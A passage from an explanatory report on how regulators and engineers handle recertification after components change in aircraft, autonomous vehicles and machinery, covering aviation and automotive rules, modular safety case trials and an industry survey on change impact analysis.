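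To calculate how often problems follow a replacement, someone would have to count every replacement, including the uneventful ones, and record how far the machines traveled afterward and in what conditions. Waymo must already have most of this data for its own fleet, since it knows what every car is running each day. A regulator could ask for it, and the number of uneventful releases would be as useful as the details of those that led to problems.

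## Approval after a change: rules, trials and surveys

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually acts after it finds a defect, so Waymo didn't need federal permission to install the software release that caused its cars to pass stopped school buses. An aircraft manufacturer generally needs approval for a comparable change before the aircraft carries passengers. In Europe, an authority approves each type of car, and the manufacturer must return to that authority when a change affects the approval. All three systems depend on someone correctly judging how far a change's effects reach.

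### Civil aviation approves the whole aircraft

One reason the FAA approves software only as part of an aircraft or engine is that a supplier can't tell from a component alone how reliable it has to be. Regulators accept a catastrophic failure only if nobody expects it to happen in the entire service life of an aircraft type. Rushby explains where the usual limit comes from. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 possible catastrophic failures each, the limit for one failure is:

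1 / (10,000,000 × 100) = 1 in a billion per flight hour

Regulators now use this figure as a standard guide, but whether a failure is catastrophic depends on the aircraft. The software guidelines also base their requirements on how severe a failure would be. The 1992 version, DO-178B, had 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 28 for software whose failure would be minor. A program with all the evidence required for one aircraft could therefore be 38 objectives short on another.

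Under US aviation rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the applicant has to show that the changed parts and everything they affect meet the rules. If the FAA considers a major change significant, the aircraft generally has to meet the newest rules, except in areas the change doesn't affect, where the manufacturer can keep its earlier evidence.

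The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of misjudging a change, and why examining a whole aircraft is a safeguard only if the examiners know what has changed. It was certified as a modification of the 737, first approved in 1967. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far a new software function could move the horizontal tail in one step from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA certification engineers later told the US Department of Transportation's inspector general that they hadn't known about the increase. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings caused the function to push the nose down repeatedly, and two crashes killed 346 people.

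DO-297 lets companies reuse some evidence for integrated modular avionics, in which many programs share the same computers. Conmy and Bate, in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, explain that an authority can approve data about a component without certifying the component, which makes the data easier to reuse. Designers who expect to reuse a component must describe its limits and assumptions in depth from the start. But apart from partitioning, Rushby writes, the guidance essentially requires them to show that each function works both alone and with the other software on a fully loaded computer. Engineers could reuse a replacement program's own test results, but they would still have to repeat the tests of the loaded computer.

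The FAA's Advisory Circular 20-148 covers reusable software such as operating systems, libraries and communication programs. It lets a developer carry evidence about the software from one certification to the next. The aircraft manufacturer still has to show that the software is safe in the new aircraft.

### Road vehicles

The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 has a similar concept, the "safety element out of context", which is a component that a supplier develops for no particular vehicle, using assumed safety requirements. A carmaker can keep the supplier's evidence if the assumptions match the vehicle, but a mismatch triggers a reassessment. For example, the supplier of the 1.0-second perception system might assume brakes that can slow the vehicle at 5 meters per second squared, and the weaker brakes would not meet that assumption. Conmy and Bate noted in 2014 that the standard required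 engineers to manage such mismatches but gave no guidance on how.

ISO 26262 is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, but UN Regulation 156, on software updates, is binding in countries that apply it. It has been in force since 2021. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's procedures for managing updates, and the certificate is valid for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must determine which other systems depend on the updated one, whether the update adds or alters functions, and whether it affects anything covered by an existing approval. If it affects an approval, the manufacturer may need an extension or a new approval.

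If a company retrains a pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking, the update could affect the car's approval for emergency braking. The company would have to assess the effect and perhaps repeat the braking tests, but the car's approvals for lights and seat belts would stay valid. Separating the approvals this way is sensible, but it relies on the manufacturer's list of dependencies. A certified update procedure might also have missed the unlisted dependency behind Waymo's school bus recall.

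The newest rules cover automated driving itself and were adopted on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. The rules consist of two parallel texts, a UN Regulation for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types and a Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States. The regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the UN Regulation as number 185.

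The global text requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor vehicles after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). At a UN meeting in March, Japan's representative explained that both drafts rely on these measures more than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A company that replaces a component therefore has to explain which old evidence still applies, and an assessor has to judge the explanation, whereas with a fixed test the company could run the test again and report the result.

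Countries that apply the regulation normally accept each other's approvals, so a mistaken judgment by one authority's assessors could affect all of them. Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive vehicles approved elsewhere. Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval.

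The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the agreement behind it, a new regulation cannot take effect if more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of notification. Countries have to put the global text into their own law. The United States planned to publish a draft for public comment, and China described national rules that are based on the global text but more detailed.

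The monitoring rules could also provide some of the data needed to calculate how often problems follow a replacement. ERTICO expects the rules to give public bodies harmonized access to data (*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

### Robots and other machinery

The UN Regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, but probably not the sidewalk delivery robot. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups thought delivery robots might need a vehicle category in the future. In the European Union, the delivery robot probably counts as machinery, as a warehouse robot does.

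The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from January 20, 2027, replacing a directive that doesn't define when a modified machine needs a new assessment. The new regulation calls this a "substantial modification". A physical or digital change counts as one if it meets all these conditions:

- It happens after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
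- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes people add guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or take extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a warehouse installs a planner that drives its robots faster. If the robots now need a longer-range safety scanner and a reprogrammed safety controller, the change is probably substantial. If it is, the warehouse takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and has to assess the robot's conformity again. It doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of the robot that the change doesn't affect, but it must show that those aspects are unaffected.

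The last condition narrows the definition. A new planner that routes the robot closer to people may increase the risk, but if it doesn't require a new protective device, the change isn't substantial. The warehouse would still have duties to its workers under other laws. The second condition gives manufacturers a reason to plan for replacement. A robot maker could specify the range of speeds, clearances and response times that any future planner must meet, and assess the robot's safety across that whole range. Installing a planner that stays within the range would then arguably be a foreseen change.

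### A second safety case for the same aircraft

The rules let companies keep any evidence that is unaffected by a change, and modular safety cases are supposed to make that evidence easier to identify. The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium that included BAE Systems, AgustaWestland and General Dynamics, tried the method on a real aircraft program. The UK Ministry of Defence funded the trial, which Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues describe in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*.

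The ministry was buying an aircraft from BAE Systems, and engineers were writing a conventional safety case for the software in its mission computer. The group wrote a modular safety case for the same software in parallel. The aircraft program could rely on the conventional safety case, so the trial added little risk.

Fenn and colleagues report that, in the member companies, the cost of recertifying all but the most trivial changes depended on the size of the system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The group wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead.

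As Kelly had recommended, the engineers chose module boundaries by listing likely changes, such as new air force requirements and hardware going out of production. They then wrote a contract for each software element, stating in ordinary language what the element guaranteed and how it depended on other elements.

The trial exposed several problems with the method:

- **Direct references spread changes.** A change to one module's goal would also require a change to any module whose away goals refer to it. The group put a separate contract between the modules, so that engineers would only have to update the contract.
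- **Tables had too little room for reasons.** Kelly had proposed recording contracts between modules in tables. The engineers found it difficult to explain in a table why a match was valid, so they wrote each contract as a small argument in GSN.
- **Large arguments became confusing.** The group nested modules inside others and hid the inner ones from the rest of the argument.
- **Likely changes conflicted.** The best boundaries for one expected change often weren't the best for another, or didn't match the software's design.

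The engineers also had to extract the dependencies by hand from an existing design. Fenn and colleagues considered the manual analysis adequate for this software but recommended a more formal one where the risk is higher. They expected greater benefits from starting earlier, while the design could still change.

The trial showed that engineers can write a modular safety case for a full-sized system. It didn't test whether the modular version made changes cheaper. Fenn and colleagues don't report replacing any components, and they describe the procedure for handling changes as still immature. The trial covered only software, so it left out the physical interactions that make aircraft regulators cautious.

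### Later work on the group's method

The group refined its method through further trials into an eight-step process. The fifth step is to assess the effect of a change. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat found in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* that the official example gave only the results of this step. They tried to supply the missing detail using the fuel gauge of a Scania truck. A fuel gauge is a safety component because a driver who unexpectedly runs out of fuel can lose power steering and braking.

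In one hypothetical change, engineers would add a display of the distance a truck could still travel. To make room for it, they would merge the program that warns of low fuel into the one that estimates the fuel level. Each piece of evidence in the safety argument came with a list of the design documents and software versions it depended on. When a version changed, software could flag every test that relied on the old one.

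The method flagged elements in three of the five modules, including two pieces of test evidence and the whole module for the warning program. It did not list the module for the fuel-estimating program, even though that program takes over the warning and its argument presumably has to change. The written argument also contains a mistake that version numbers can't reveal. The warning program's contract guarantees a low-fuel warning, but the matching goal is that the program provides the fuel level. The example demonstrates the method, but nobody made the change in a real truck or measured the work.

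### Reusing a component's evidence in a wheel loader

In *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues (2016) tried to reuse a software component together with its safety evidence. The component automatically positions the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a construction machine with a bucket on the arm. Its developers had not designed it for a particular machine. The researchers placed it in a model of the arm controller of a compact wheel loader, a machine that often works near pedestrians.

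The main hazard was an unintended arm movement, which a faulty angle reading could cause. The component came with an analysis of how it passes on failures, in rules such as "a wrong angle reading produces a wrong arm command". Šljivo and colleagues turned these rules into contracts. One contract assumes that the angle reading and the chosen position are right, and guarantees that the arm command then won't be wrong. The machine satisfies this assumption with two angle sensors, a program that compares them, and a code that detects errors in stored data. Software then generated part of the safety argument from the contracts and their evidence.

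The researchers' biggest difficulty was making the failure analysis complete. The component has five inputs. The analysis considered three kinds of failure for four of them and two kinds for the fifth, and each input can also be correct, so the number of combinations is:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 768

Analysts can cover many combinations with one rule, but they will still leave some out. Šljivo and colleagues dealt with this by listing in the contract every kind of failure the analysis considered. Engineers can reuse the analysis in a new machine only if no other kind of failure can reach the component. For example, the analysis didn't consider a wrong value in the signal that requests automatic positioning, so a machine where that could happen would need a new analysis or a filter that blocks the failure.

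This is a practical answer to the mismatched assumptions that Conmy and Bate describe, but the evidence for the method as a whole is limited. Šljivo and colleagues didn't have the controller's code, so they couldn't fully confirm that the rules were correct or complete. People still had to finish the argument by hand, and the generated part didn't establish whether the software runs on schedule, which is what went wrong in Desai and colleagues' drone crashes. The study set out to test whether reuse was feasible, and it includes no figures for effort or comparison with engineers who started from scratch.

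### How engineers trace the effects of a change

Usual practice is much less systematic than these methods. de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016), in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, asked practitioners how they work out which safety evidence a change affects. The 97 valid responses came from people who had worked in 28 countries and 16 fields, of which aerospace was the most common. Of the 84 who answered questions about when they did this work, 43 percent said that in most or all projects they did it to recertify a modified system, and 35 percent said they did it that often to reuse a component in a new system.

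Most respondents traced the effects of some kinds of change entirely by hand.

| What changed | Share who traced the effects entirely by hand |
|---|---|
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68% |
| Information about reused components | 59% |
| Safety case | 56% |
| Requirements | 40% |
| Source code | 32% |

Engineers had the least software support for assumptions and the most for source code. This is unfortunate for anyone replacing a component, because a failed assumption destroyed Ariane 5, while mistakes in source code may be easier to find by testing.

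The answers about safety cases are also worrying. Twenty-nine percent of respondents said that changes to other evidence had never affected the safety case or had done so in only a few projects. De la Vara and colleagues suggest three explanations: engineers may write the safety case after most changes are over, the changes may not matter to it, or companies may not be updating it properly. The survey results don't show which is correct. Writing the safety case late would also be a problem, because engineers who do so are likely to look for evidence that supports the finished design.

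Half of the respondents lacked adequate tools in most or all projects, and a third had difficulty working out how a change affected the safety of the system. Only 20 percent said that assessors often lacked confidence in how they had managed a change. The changes may have been managed well, or assessors may have had trouble seeing what was missing. More experienced respondents reported only slightly fewer difficulties, so hiring experienced staff may not help much.

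The researchers recruited volunteers through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts, so the percentages may not represent the industry. The answers also date from November 2013 to January 2014. Newer software, including language models that can search thousands of documents, has probably reduced the manual work since then, but it's less clear that companies now record their assumptions better. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018), a doctoral thesis, still cites the lack of guidance in safety standards on maintaining a safety case after a change as a main reason for the research.

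### Has anyone measured the savings?

None of these trials measured a saving. Fenn and colleagues state that recertification can cost as much as the original approval, based on the companies' own analysis, without published figures. They predicted that modular methods would reduce this cost. Šljivo and colleagues cite an estimate that producing verification evidence costs more than $100 per line of code, and up to $1,000 for highly critical software. At those rates, the evidence for a 50,000-line planner would cost $5 million to $50 million. This explains why companies want to reuse evidence, but it doesn't show how much of the cost they can avoid.

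Modular safety cases also cost more to set up, because engineers have to analyze dependencies and write contracts in advance. The method pays for itself after this many changes:

extra cost of the modular safety case / saving per change

If the modular version costs an extra $300,000 and saves $100,000 per change, it recovers that cost after three changes. If it saves only $20,000 per change, it takes 15 changes, and some systems never change that many times. Fenn and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for large systems with many expected changes. A company that retrains a detector every month would reach 15 changes in little more than a year, so driverless cars and delivery robots may be better candidates for the method than the aircraft it was developed for.

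No trial had a control group, although the avionics trial came close. It produced two safety cases for the same software, and the engineers could have made the same changes to both and recorded the hours. Fenn and colleagues report no such comparison. A good experiment would give the two versions to separate teams and include some changes with hidden effects, such as a new meaning for "flaps extended". The experimenters would need to count both the effects each team missed and the hours it worked, because a team can save time by checking less.
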